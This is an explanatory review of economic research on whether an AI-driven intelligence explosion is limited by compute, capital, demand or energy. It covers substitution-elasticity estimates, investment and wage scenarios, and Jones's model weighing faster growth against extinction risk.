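The elasticity of substitution between research compute and research labour, σ_R, measures how easily more or better researchers can make up for a fixed supply of computing power. If researchers become 1 percent more expensive relative to compute, companies use σ_R percent more compute per researcher. At a σ_R of 0, every unit of research needs fixed amounts of compute and labour, so extra researchers add nothing without more compute. At a high σ_R, extra researchers can replace chips by designing experiments more carefully, choosing better ones or learning more from small ones.

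The table shows how much research effort rises if the number of researchers grows while the compute for experiments stays the same. It uses the constant-elasticity formula and gives researchers and compute equal weight.

| σ_R | 10 times as many researchers | 1,000 times as many | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.89 | 2.9 | 16 | about 300 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none |
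| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | none |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply this to the software loop with a fixed number of chips. If σ_R is above 1 and researchers do not duplicate each other's work, software progress accelerates without limit whenever β is below 1. For this to happen when σ_R is exactly 1, β must be below labour's share of research costs, which one estimate puts at about a third. If σ_R is below 1, β must be below zero, the same condition as for a constant number of human researchers. Whitfill and Wu find a negative β fairly implausible.

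The usual estimate for software, a β of about 1, allows an explosion only if σ_R is above 1. Even then, the acceleration may come late. With a β of 0.7, a σ_R of 2.58 and equal weights, software improves 8 percent more slowly than at the start once it is ten times as good, and 2.6 times as fast as at the start once it is a thousand times as good. If σ_R is 1 instead, software that is a thousand times as good improves at a quarter of the original speed.

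### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu were the first to estimate σ_R for frontier AI companies. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. DeepMind's data start in 2014 and DeepSeek's in 2023.

Their method assumes that companies choose the cheapest mix of compute and staff for the research they want to do. The formula for research effort then implies

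ln(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ_R · ln(pay ÷ price of compute)

If compute per employee rises quickly as compute becomes cheaper relative to pay, σ_R is high. Whitfill and Wu allow each company its own constant and estimate σ_R at 2.58 (standard error 0.34). By this estimate, AI researchers could easily make up for a shortage of chips.

This equation ignores the size of the models that companies are trying to improve. An experiment that taught researchers something about a small model in 2016 may say little about a model trained with a million times as much compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore run a second version, in which the research input is the number of experiments near the size of the largest models. They count these by dividing research compute by training compute. This adds a term to the equation:

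ln(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ_R · ln(pay ÷ price of compute) + (1 − σ_R) · ln(training compute)

The estimate of σ_R drops to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. By this estimate, extra researchers achieve almost nothing without more chips.

### Why one extra term reverses the result

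Staff received a shrinking share of research spending during these years. In the first version, compute became much cheaper, so the shrinking share suggests that companies were replacing people with compute. In the second version, the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages, because the largest models grew faster than chips became cheaper. Companies kept buying experiments as they became more expensive, so they probably couldn't do without them, and the same shrinking share suggests that people cannot replace experiments.

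Whitfill and Wu did not have figures for research compute, so they took the ratio from a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong, because that estimate then assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed.

The assumption also weakens the comparison between the two versions. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the left side of the equation is training compute per employee, up to a constant. The second version then explains training compute per employee partly by training compute itself. It accounts for 98 percent of the variation, but it can only measure whether staff numbers moved with prices once the size of training runs is taken into account.

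Whitfill and Wu argue that if the first version were right, adding training compute would not have changed its estimate. But if the ratio between the two kinds of compute was fixed, the estimate would probably have changed whichever version was right, so the test is little help in choosing between them.

Assuming too low a ratio of experiment to training compute does no harm if the true ratio stayed constant, because the constant in the equation absorbs the error, but it is a problem if the ratio changed over time. Epoch AI has since estimated that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs, a ratio of nine to one instead of the assumed one to three. The two figures may count different things, but the gap shows how little outsiders know about this input.

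Whitfill and Wu also repeated both estimates with different data and methods.

| Data or method | σ_R for compute | σ_R for frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

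They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the 0.89 estimate is below 1 while the rest of its column is above 1. By their own condition, 0.89 would rule out an explosion at any positive β. The estimate for 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so it can't be distinguished from 1 either.

Data from four companies cannot settle whether computing power limits AI research. Pay, staff, chip performance and model size all rose together, so many different equations fit the data well. The headcounts include sales and office staff, and much of the pay data comes from job advertisements and salary websites. Compute per employee also rose enormously over the period, whereas in a software explosion it would fall, because researchers would multiply while chips stayed the same. The formula assumes that σ_R is the same whether compute per employee rises or falls, and the data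 provide no test of this.

In practice, the two versions differ in how well a small experiment predicts what will happen in a large model. Whitfill and Wu include a factor for this and show that it makes no difference as long as it stays constant. But if AI systems doing research became better than people at learning about large models from small experiments, each chip would yield a growing number of useful experiments, and a σ_R near 0 would no longer stop progress.

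### Five inputs that could run short

"Compute" can mean several things in this debate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper from September 2026, distinguishes between compute for experiments, for running AI researchers (inference) and for training the final model. It also lists human labour and data as other inputs that could run short.

Human labour limits progress if AI can do only some parts of research, for example because it can't tell which ideas are worth trying. Experiments limit progress if σ_R is low. Inference limits it if a company has few spare chips, because the company can then run only a few AI researchers, however capable they are. No AI company has published how much it spends on running AI researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must therefore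 have started below 1 percent, and its growth reduced the share left for experiments and other research.

Training compute could become the limit if new algorithms work well only in very large models. In an extreme case that the paper considers, better algorithms add nothing once they have outrun the available training compute. Data could also run short. Some researchers argue that most progress in algorithms has really been progress in data, such as filtering out poor text, which a company can do only once. Practice tasks for training models are easier to produce in quantity, and AI could help design them.

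Any of these shortages can make an acceleration temporary. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one. Even if that process no longer needs any compute, the total only halves. Likewise, software that already uses half of a chip's potential can at most double in speed.

The paper then asks how strong the loop is today. It multiplies three quantities, and progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1:

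return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI capability from better algorithms > 1

Capability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. Past models suggest a value of 6.5 index points for the third quantity. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, as have research inputs, so the return to research is 1. The loop therefore needs each extra index point to raise research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent.

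Between February 2025 and 2026, Anthropic's publicly available models gained 16 points. If AI made researchers four times as productive over that time, as staff at Anthropic reported in a survey, each point raised their productivity by about 9 percent. The loop would then have a bit more than half the strength it needs. According to the paper, the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but the gain per point is probably rising.

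The result is less certain than the gap between 9 and 15 percent suggests, because estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. The highest estimate the paper cites, ten times a year, implies a return to research of 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, so the loop would already be strong enough. With an estimate for small models of 1.5 times a year, the threshold is 42 percent.

### Capability and efficiency

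*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) looks more closely at how better AI turns into more research. It divides research into tasks, where neglecting one holds back the others, and keeps the numbers of human researchers and chips fixed. AI can then improve either by becoming able to do more of the tasks (capability) or by using less computing power for the tasks it can already do (efficiency).

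Progress keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people become weak links. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, and the number of AI researchers never grows. When labour for research has been growing at a steady rate, the two conditions are

efficiency growth ÷ growth in research labour > 1

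shrinkage of the human share of tasks ÷ [(1 − σ) · growth in research labour] > 1

In the long run, the slower of capability and efficiency gains determines the speed, so extra capability cannot make up for slow gains in efficiency. In earlier models, AI already did all the research. Tadepalli's conditions instead use the pace of automation, which researchers can observe today.

The natural logarithm of research labour has grown by 0.86 a year, so staff numbers have multiplied by about 2.4 each year. Efficiency has grown by 0.92 on the same scale. The first ratio, efficiency growth divided by labour growth, is therefore 1.07, which is barely enough. For capability, Tadepalli uses measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, of how long a task AI can complete half of the time. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of the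 growth to software. Under an assumption about how research work divides into short and long tasks, each doubling automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work, which makes the second ratio 3.45.

The 60 percent capability figure comes from only 15 tasks, each of which took people longer than four hours. If Tadepalli had included every task longer than one hour, each doubling would automate only 30 percent of the remaining work and the ratio would be about 1.4. That is still above 1, so efficiency remains the more likely limit.

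Tadepalli also made 200,000 random draws of all the inputs from plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws, only the capability condition in 37 percent, only the efficiency condition in 7 percent and neither in 7 percent. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together. Tadepalli stresses that the 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

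Tadepalli's model also leaves out the limit that Whitfill and Wu examined, because its chips only run AI researchers and its experiments use none. The σ in the formula is GATE's 0.61 for substitution across tasks, not σ_R. The 49 percent therefore applies only if experiments never run short of chips. If σ_R is near 0, an explosion is much less likely than that.

### How much progress comes from algorithms

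Both autumn papers depend on how fast algorithms improve. The table divides several estimates of that rate by two measures of growth in research effort, and a result above 1 favours an explosion. Tadepalli's baseline counts only staff as research effort. The upper end of Tadepalli's range, taken from work by Ho and Whitfill, also counts the growing compute that companies use for experiments.

| What the estimate measures | Yearly gain in efficiency | Return, counting only staff | Return, counting experiments too |
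|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, compute to train to a fixed performance, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Language models, all of development | 3.5 times | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Language models, all of development, a later estimate | 10 times | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Compute to run a model that reaches a fixed score on science questions | 3.2 times | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Image recognition | 2.5 times | 1.1 | 0.8 |
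| Only the gains that do not depend on a model's size, 2012–2023 | 1.1 times | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The 2.7 comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who studied 231 language models in 2024 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a margin of error from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Tadepalli's 0.92 is a weighted average that gives half the weight to the estimate for running a model, because reducing the compute needed to run a model increases the number of AI researchers.

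Counting experiments as a research input lowers every return by a quarter, so Tadepalli's baseline falls from 1.07 to 0.80. Calculating the return from headcounts assumes that the experiments contributed nothing.

The last row of the table comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old model designs with and without individual improvements. They account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency over those 11 years, of which 2,700-fold comes from changes that help larger models more. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites an example from the same study, the transformer, which is the design behind today's language models. It was about 6 times as efficient as the design it replaced at 10^15 calculations, 28 times at 10^17, and, by extrapolation, 91 times at the scale where researchers introduced it in 2017. Much of that benefit would not have appeared if training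 runs had stopped growing.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that this weakens the case for an explosion with a fixed stock of chips, but thinks the effect is small. Companies probably compare each model with the one before, so only the recent growth in compute inflates their estimates of algorithmic progress. In Davidson's example, which uses invented numbers, a year of algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 3.3 at the new model's size and 2.5 at the old model's size.

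That is a drop of about a quarter in logarithms, which determine the return. A return of 3 would still be well above 1 after such a drop, but Tadepalli's 1.07 would fall to about 0.8. Since the numbers are invented, this shows only that a modest correction could decide whether the return is above 1. The companies could calculate the real correction by training their newest algorithms at last year's scale.

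The newest evidence comes from Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Kaplan (2026) writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train. That is less than twice the compute of the largest training run at the start of 2025, although training compute had been growing four- to fivefold a year. In a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov points out that the strongest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

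Kaplan's statement is good evidence that software can advance quickly without much larger training runs. It also counts against the extreme case in which better algorithms are worthless unless training compute keeps up. It is much weaker evidence about σ_R, because it covers the compute used to train finished models, not the compute used to discover how to build them. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company that used nine-tenths of its chips for experiments could report small training runs and rapid algorithmic progress even if σ_R were 0.

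Evidence that AI research is speeding up has the same gap. Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year ago, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), which summarises an evaluation by METR. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

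Another explanation, which the blogger nostalgebraist offers in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, is that Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced the method, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Both companies were adding chips throughout, so we can't tell from either speed-up what would happen if the supply of chips were fixed.

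### Experiments that would measure σ_R

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes three ways to test whether computing power limits AI research. An AI company could give randomly chosen teams different amounts of staff and compute and compare their progress. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled.

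In principle, the three answers are enough to calculate σ_R. Doubling both inputs shows how much effort teams waste on duplicated work, and the other two answers show how much progress rises when only one input doubles. But doubling is too small a change to estimate σ_R precisely. With equal weights and no duplication, doubling only the researchers would raise progress by 33 percent if σ_R is 0.5, by 41 percent if it is 1 and by 47 percent if it is 2.58. Few managers could guess precisely enough to tell these results apart, and a trial would need a great many teams to do so.

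A tenfold increase in research labour would separate the three cases much better, giving 1.8, 3.2 and 4.6 times the progress. No company can hire ten times as many scientists for a trial, but it can give some teams ten times as much AI labour while holding their compute for experiments constant. The result would reflect the weaknesses of current AI models as researchers, so companies would have to repeat the trial as the models improve.

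Such a trial should also vary the size of the models teams work on, because Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ in how they treat model size. If extra AI labour helps as much on frontier-sized models as on small ones, the first estimate is closer to the truth. Companies could also test ideas at a thousandth of full size and record how often the best ones are still the best at full size.

Better records would help even without a trial. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has started to report how it divides its compute. A few years of such figures from several companies would replace the assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials of their own, but only the companies have enough chips for the most informative ones.

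## Where the capital and the customers come from

Capital other than chips can also run short. When AI raises productivity, the economy gets the full gain in output only if people pay for more machines, buildings and power stations, and then buy what these produce. Most of the models cover both conditions with one assumption or leave them out.

In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, TFP is 13.4 percent above its path without AI at the start of 2030, but GDP is 32.4 percent above. Most of the difference comes from a capital stock that is 56.3 percent larger. Growth accounting multiplies three effects:

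GDP ratio ≈ TFP ratio × (capital ratio)^(capital's share) × (employment ratio)^(labour's share)

Capital's share of income rises from 40 to 55 percent in this scenario, averaging about 47 percent. The extra capital then multiplies output by 1.24, and higher unemployment multiplies it by 0.95. Multiplying 1.134 × 1.24 × 0.95 gives about 1.34, close to the reported result. Without the extra capital, GDP would be only about 8 percent higher.

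### How readily people supply capital

The elasticity of capital supply, ε, is the percentage by which the capital stock grows when the return on capital rises by 1 percent. If ε is 0, the capital stock stays the same whatever the return. If ε is infinite, investors supply any amount of capital at the old return. In the extreme scenario, the yearly return before wear and tear rises from 11.5 to about 13.3 percent, a 16 percent increase. If ε is 3, the capital stock then grows by a factor of 1.16 cubed, or 1.56.

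Korinek and colleagues set ε to 3, half the value of about 6 implied by Moll, Rachel and Restrepo's 2022 model. The economy in that model takes decades to adjust, and much of the evidence suggests that capital responds less than Moll and colleagues assume. But even 3 is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would allow. Korinek and colleagues justify it by noting that much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which companies finance on a world market and build in a year or two.

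Capital in the model is worth 3.5 times annual GDP, so the required 56 percent increase is worth about two years of GDP. Nearly all of it has to be built between mid-2026 and 2030, which takes extra investment of roughly half of GDP every year, on top of the quarter or so that the economy needs to invest anyway. Because most of the growth comes late, investment in the final year would be about as large as GDP itself. The United States could manage this only with foreign money, which the model allows. The world as a whole cannot borrow, so an ε of 3 is hard to defend if every large economy follows the extreme path at once. The substantial scenario needs extra investment of about 14 percent of GDP a year, which is still a lot but easier to imagine.

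Scarce capital also affects wages. In a competitive economy, the whole productivity gain goes either to workers or to the owners of capital:

0.6 × rise in wages + 0.4 × rise in the return on capital ≈ rise in TFP

In the substantial scenario, the right-hand side is about 3.2 percent. If investors supplied unlimited capital at the old return, workers would get all 3.2 points and wages would rise by about 5.5 percent. At an ε of 3, the return rises by 4.6 percent, which uses up 1.8 of the 3.2 points, and wages rise by only 1.9 percent.

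Korinek and colleagues set ε to 3 in all three scenarios, then rerun two with other values. The reruns include unemployment, so the wage figures differ slightly from those above. GDP, wages and capital are given as percentages above the path without AI.

| ε | Substantial: GDP | Substantial: average wage | Extreme: GDP | Extreme: average wage | Extreme: capital stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | −1.6 | 21.3 | −9.2 | 33.5 |
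| 3 (baseline) | 8.3 | 2.1 | 32.4 | 9.7 | 56.3 |
| 6 | 9.1 | 3.7 | 37.2 | 18.3 | 67.1 |
| Unlimited | 10.0 | 5.6 | 43.3 | 30.1 | 82.2 |

The GDP gain in the extreme scenario doubles from the top row to the bottom, and the change in the average wage goes from a 9 percent loss to a 30 percent gain. Whether AI raises wages therefore depends on ε, which the headline figures leave out.

Average wages rise only if ε is above a threshold, which is about 1.3 in the substantial scenario under Korinek and colleagues' approximate formula. The threshold depends heavily on how much AI cuts the cost of the tasks it takes over. If AI took over the same tasks but made them only 10 percent cheaper, the threshold would be about 8.6, and wages would fall even at an ε of 6. Workers would lose those tasks, firms would bid up the price of capital to replace workers, and there would be little extra output to share.

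Korinek and colleagues treat all capital as one good that loses 5 percent of its value a year, which probably makes capital look easier to add than it is. In GATE, 30 percent of chips wear out each year. If half of the extra capital in the extreme scenario were chips that wore out at that rate, replacing them would take more than a fifth of GDP every year.

They also leave out the usual link between growth and saving. People who expect to be much richer soon will save now only if the return is high. With the preferences in Korinek and Suh's simulations, consumption growth of 10 percent a year requires a return of 24 percent after depreciation. The return in the extreme scenario is 8.3 percent. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that adding this link could raise the return substantially, and they plan to include it in a later version.

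### GATE's $25 trillion

Under GATE's default settings, the planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24 percent of world output. For comparison, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, reports in its *Annual Economic Report 2026* that the five largest cloud companies will spend over $1 trillion on AI in 2025 and 2026 combined.

Potlogea and Ho trace the result to the value of human work. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all of their work would capture much of that. If it captured the full amount, bringing full automation forward by six months would be worth $25 trillion. The planner also counts every benefit, whoever receives it, and knows in advance that automation will succeed.

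Potlogea and Ho tried to lower the figure with two of the additions from their more conservative runs. Limiting the benefits that investors see barely changed investment in 2025. Adding uncertainty about how far automation can go cut it from 24 to about 15 percent of world output, still many times actual spending.

Potlogea and Ho offer two readings of the gap. The world may be investing far too little, because AI companies keep only a small part of the value they create or because investors find such a large change hard to believe. Or the model may be wrong about something investors can see, such as the cost of the robots that physical work requires. Investors may also expect regulation or heavy taxes on their profits. Potlogea and Ho cannot say which explanation matters most, but they think the result is at least some evidence that the world invests too little.

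That evidence is weak because the $25 trillion comes from the same run as the implausible forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027. The investment pays off well in that run because the model's AI automates work quickly and firms adopt it without delay, so a reader who rejects the growth forecast has no reason to accept the investment figure.

Other models give a different pattern of investment over time. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) finds that the best share of output to invest in AI falls at first and later rises. AI's effect on research makes early investment attractive, but the return drops as ideas become harder to find. The benefits of automation build up slowly and justify more investment later.

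Companies may be investing too much, according to one model. Hsiao (2026), in *The AI investment race is building its own bust, BIS paper warns*, describes a working paper that models technology companies racing to dominate AI. In the model, they build about one and a half times as much computing capacity as is efficient. Part of what each company wins comes from its rivals, so the prize is worth more to the company than to the industry as a whole. In the BIS report's version of the model, the industry's surplus shrinks as investment rises, and it can turn negative if AI disappoints.

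This finding contradicts GATE less directly than it seems to. The BIS model subtracts investment and debt payments from the revenue of AI companies, while GATE's planner weighs investment against the consumption of everyone in the world. Companies could be spending more than their earnings will justify even if the world would be better off if they spent more.

How companies raise the money also matters for ε. *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026) reports that a growing share of AI investment comes from long-term debt and off-balance-sheet arrangements. Borrowing lets companies build faster than their profits alone would allow, which supports a high ε while lenders are confident. But lenders can withdraw suddenly, and the BIS report warns that disappointing returns could turn the boom into a long investment slump, which a model with a fixed ε cannot show.

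### Whether anyone will buy the output

Korinek and colleagues assume that customers buy whatever the economy can make, and acknowledge that their model leaves out the feedback in which job losses reduce spending and cause more job losses. In *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, a BIS working paper from October 2026, Rungcharoenkitkul argues that weak demand could stop an AI boom. Automation raises the share of output that goes into investment and leaves less for consumers, so companies that develop new AI products may find that their market has shrunk.

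In the BIS report's model, as in other task-based models, machines can take over a growing share of tasks. Households are either workers or owners of capital, and workers spend more of each extra dollar than owners do. Firms pay to automate another task only if they expect enough future profit from it. Each task they automate moves income from workers to owners, which reduces the spending that would make automating the next task profitable.

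Rungcharoenkitkul sets most of the inputs, such as profit margins and how quickly new products replace old ones, to standard values. He then varies how much work AI can automate and how far innovation depends on consumer spending. This produces four futures:

- In the first, people remain essential and output keeps growing by 2 percent a year.
- In the second, AI raises the growth rate by a fixed amount.
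- In the third, growth keeps accelerating and labour's share of income falls towards zero.
- In the fourth, the demand bottleneck, growth rises at first and then drops below its old trend because firms stop automating.

The third and fourth futures can start from the same technology, so the outcome depends on how strongly innovation relies on consumers. The assumption that it does is open to question, because companies also sell to other companies. A chip designer earns money from data centres whether or not their owners buy more food and clothing. If investment rewards innovation as much as consumption does, consumer demand is no longer a bottleneck.

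The consumer market can grow even as consumers' share of output falls. Demand becomes a problem only if that share falls faster than output rises. If consumption falls from 80 to 50 percent of output, for example, consumers still spend more than before as long as output has grown by more than 60 percent. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, the fully automated economy invests 56 percent of its output, yet consumption grows by 18 percent a year.

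A simpler model shows how a collapse could happen and what assumptions it requires. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, by aleximas, describes an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Once machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing, and each owner wants only ten fish and ten coconuts a day. The machines could produce 10,000 units, but they produce only the 200 that the owners want.

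The essay then works through a less extreme case. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20, and people also do some baseline spending that does not depend on income. GDP starts at 100. When labour's share of income falls from 60 to 5 percent and prices drop by 30 percent, GDP falls to about 52. Much of the fall comes from an assumption that cheaper goods raise baseline spending by only 5 percent, from 38 to 40. If baseline spending had doubled, GDP would have stayed at about 99.

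In this version, the money that owners save disappears from the economy. If they can invest it, keeping GDP at 100 would require investment to rise from 15 to more than 50 percent of output. The essay calls this unrealistic and lets output fall to 37 instead. GATE's planner and Korinek and Suh's economy invest on a similar scale without difficulty, because every new machine in those models earns a good return. The essay and these models differ on whether there would be enough profitable things to build.

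aleximas concludes that AI will probably not shrink the economy, though weak demand could slow its growth. People have kept finding new things to want, from air conditioning to foreign travel, and governments would probably step in before GDP fell. Central banks could also help. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, find that looser monetary policy can turn a slump caused by automation into a boom. It can do so only while there is room to cut interest rates.

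Owners do seem to spend little of their gains. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) estimates that an extra dollar of AI profits, counted as a rise in the value of people's assets, adds about 1.6 cents to consumer spending. At a return of 6.5 percent, a dollar of assets pays its owner 6.5 cents a year, so 1.6 cents is about a quarter of that income, close to the 20 cents per dollar in the essay's example.

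Demand could also fall because each firm ignores its own effect on it. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a firm that replaces a worker saves the whole wage, but the worker's lost spending hurts every firm in the market. With ten equal firms, each would bear only a tenth of the loss it causes. Firms therefore automate more than is good for them as a group, even if they foresee the fall in demand. Rungcharoenkitkul finds the reverse, that firms eventually automate too little because they foresee a smaller market.

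Falling wages can reduce the supply of capital as well as consumer demand. In a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues, discussed in the essay by aleximas, people save out of their wages when young. Automation enriches the generation that already owns capital, but the next generation earns less, saves less and leaves a smaller capital stock.

Interest rates might eventually show whether the economy is short of capital or of demand, but data from the first years of a boom would look the same in both cases. If capital is scarce, as in Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, returns stay high. If demand is the bottleneck, the interest rate that keeps the economy in balance rises at first, then falls below its pre-AI level.

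### Energy, land and other physical inputs

Korinek and colleagues' model has only two inputs, labour and capital, so it leaves out electricity and land, which could run short and might matter most when labour stops being scarce. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts that physical capital will replace human thinking as the main limit on growth once AI can do the thinking.

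The BIS report lists electricity, advanced chips and power grid equipment as already in short supply. It adds that shortages can make overinvestment worse, because companies sign long contracts to secure future capacity. Regulators in Thailand, Malaysia and Australia are limiting new demand on the grid, according to Xinhua's *Asia's grid constraints tighten as AI, data centers drive power demand* (2026). The article cites forecasts from a research unit of the ratings company Fitch that electricity use over the next decade will grow by 2.9 percent a year in Thailand, 3.3 percent in Malaysia and 5.6 percent in Vietnam.

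These rates are far below the growth rates in some economic models of AI. The BIS reports that some countries have more than halved the energy they use per unit of output in the past two decades, an improvement of about 3.5 percent a year. An economy that did the same while its electricity supply grew as fast as Vietnam's could grow by about 9 percent a year. With the same growth in electricity supply, the 18 percent growth that Korinek and Suh get after full automation would require output per unit of electricity to rise by about 12 percent a year. Replacing people with computers could increase the electricity needed per unit of output.

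Electricity use could exceed forecasts, however, because investors would pay for more power stations if AI earned very high returns. In the long run, energy would then behave much like other capital. Power stations take years to build, so energy is a stronger objection to 15 percent growth by 2030 than to 15 percent growth in 2050. Land is different because its supply is almost fixed.

How much a fixed input slows growth depends on how easily other inputs can replace it. Trammell and Korinek estimate that full automation still raises long-run growth more than tenfold, assuming that a fixed resource keeps earning 5 percent of income, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 1. Below 1, the ceiling formula for weak links applies to land and energy as well as human tasks. If a fixed resource earns 5 percent of income today, an unlimited supply of everything else could multiply output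 by at most 20 at an elasticity of 0.5, 3.6 at 0.3 and 1.4 at 0.1.

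## Discount rates, risk aversion and the value placed on survival

Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario puts GDP 32 percent higher by 2030. Whether a country should hurry towards that future, slow down or pay to make it safer depends on how much the extra income is worth to the people who would receive it, how much gains count when they come later, and how much risk of extinction a society should accept to get them. Economists express these judgements as parameters, and a modest change in one of them can change the recommendation from going ahead to stopping.

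### The Ramsey rule

The discount rate is the annual rate at which a model marks down future benefits against present ones. Economists usually derive it from a formula named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

discount rate = ρ + η · g

The growth rate of consumption per person is g. Pure time preference, ρ, is the rate at which the model discounts well-being just because it comes later. η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar adds half as much well-being for someone twice as rich, and if η is 2, it adds a quarter as much. Economists call η aversion to inequality over time, because a high value counts against asking people today to sacrifice for richer people later.

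Suppose ρ is 1 percent and η is 2. If consumption grows by 2 percent a year, the discount rate is 5 percent and, with continuous discounting, 100 units of consumption in ten years are worth about 61 today. If consumption grows by 15 percent a year, the discount rate is 31 percent and the same 100 units are worth about 4.5. A growth forecast therefore changes the discount rate. A flood wall with a fixed benefit in ten years loses more than nine-tenths of its present value if growth is 15 percent instead of 2 percent, because the people it protects will be so rich that the benefit hardly matters to them.

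Uncertainty about growth, by contrast, lowers the discount rate. If the economy is equally likely to grow by 2 or by 15 percent a year, 100 units in ten years are worth 61 today in the slow case and 4.5 in the fast case, or about 33 on average. Putting the average growth rate of 8.5 percent into the formula gives only 17. The slow case counts for more because people would need the money more, so a modeller who runs only the average path discounts the future too heavily.

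### How much risk of extinction faster growth is worth

Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, applies the same parameter η to the possibility that AI kills everyone. In the simplest version of the model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent for every year that people use it, and each of those years brings a fixed chance of human extinction. A planner who wants people to be as well off as possible runs the AI until

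value of a year of life = growth rate ÷ yearly risk of extinction

Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption. In the United States it is about 6, since economists value a year of life at around $250,000 and the average person consumes around $40,000 a year. If AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, the planner runs it until people are rich enough to value a year of life at 10 years of consumption. With a risk aversion (η) of 1, that takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and the chance of extinction is 33 percent. With an η of 2, the planner stops after 4.5 years, when consumption is 57 percent higher and the total chance of extinction has been 4 percent.

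If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the right-hand side is only 5, and the planner never switches the AI on, even at an η of 1. Jones made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off. The decision also depends on income. At an η of 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at 2.5 years' consumption, compared with 6 for the average American, and would take a gamble that the average American refuses.

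In a richer version of the model, the whole extinction risk comes at once, when people adopt the AI. The planner compares ordinary growth of 2 percent a year with either growth of 10 percent or a singularity that makes consumption infinite immediately. Jones also considers an AI that halves the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the highest extinction risk the planner accepts.

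| η | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Singularity | Singularity and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

### Why infinite income can be worth so little

When η is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, so well-being has no upper limit and infinite income is infinitely good. A planner would then accept any risk of extinction short of certainty to get infinite income, which Jones finds unappealing. When η is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and well-being approaches a ceiling.

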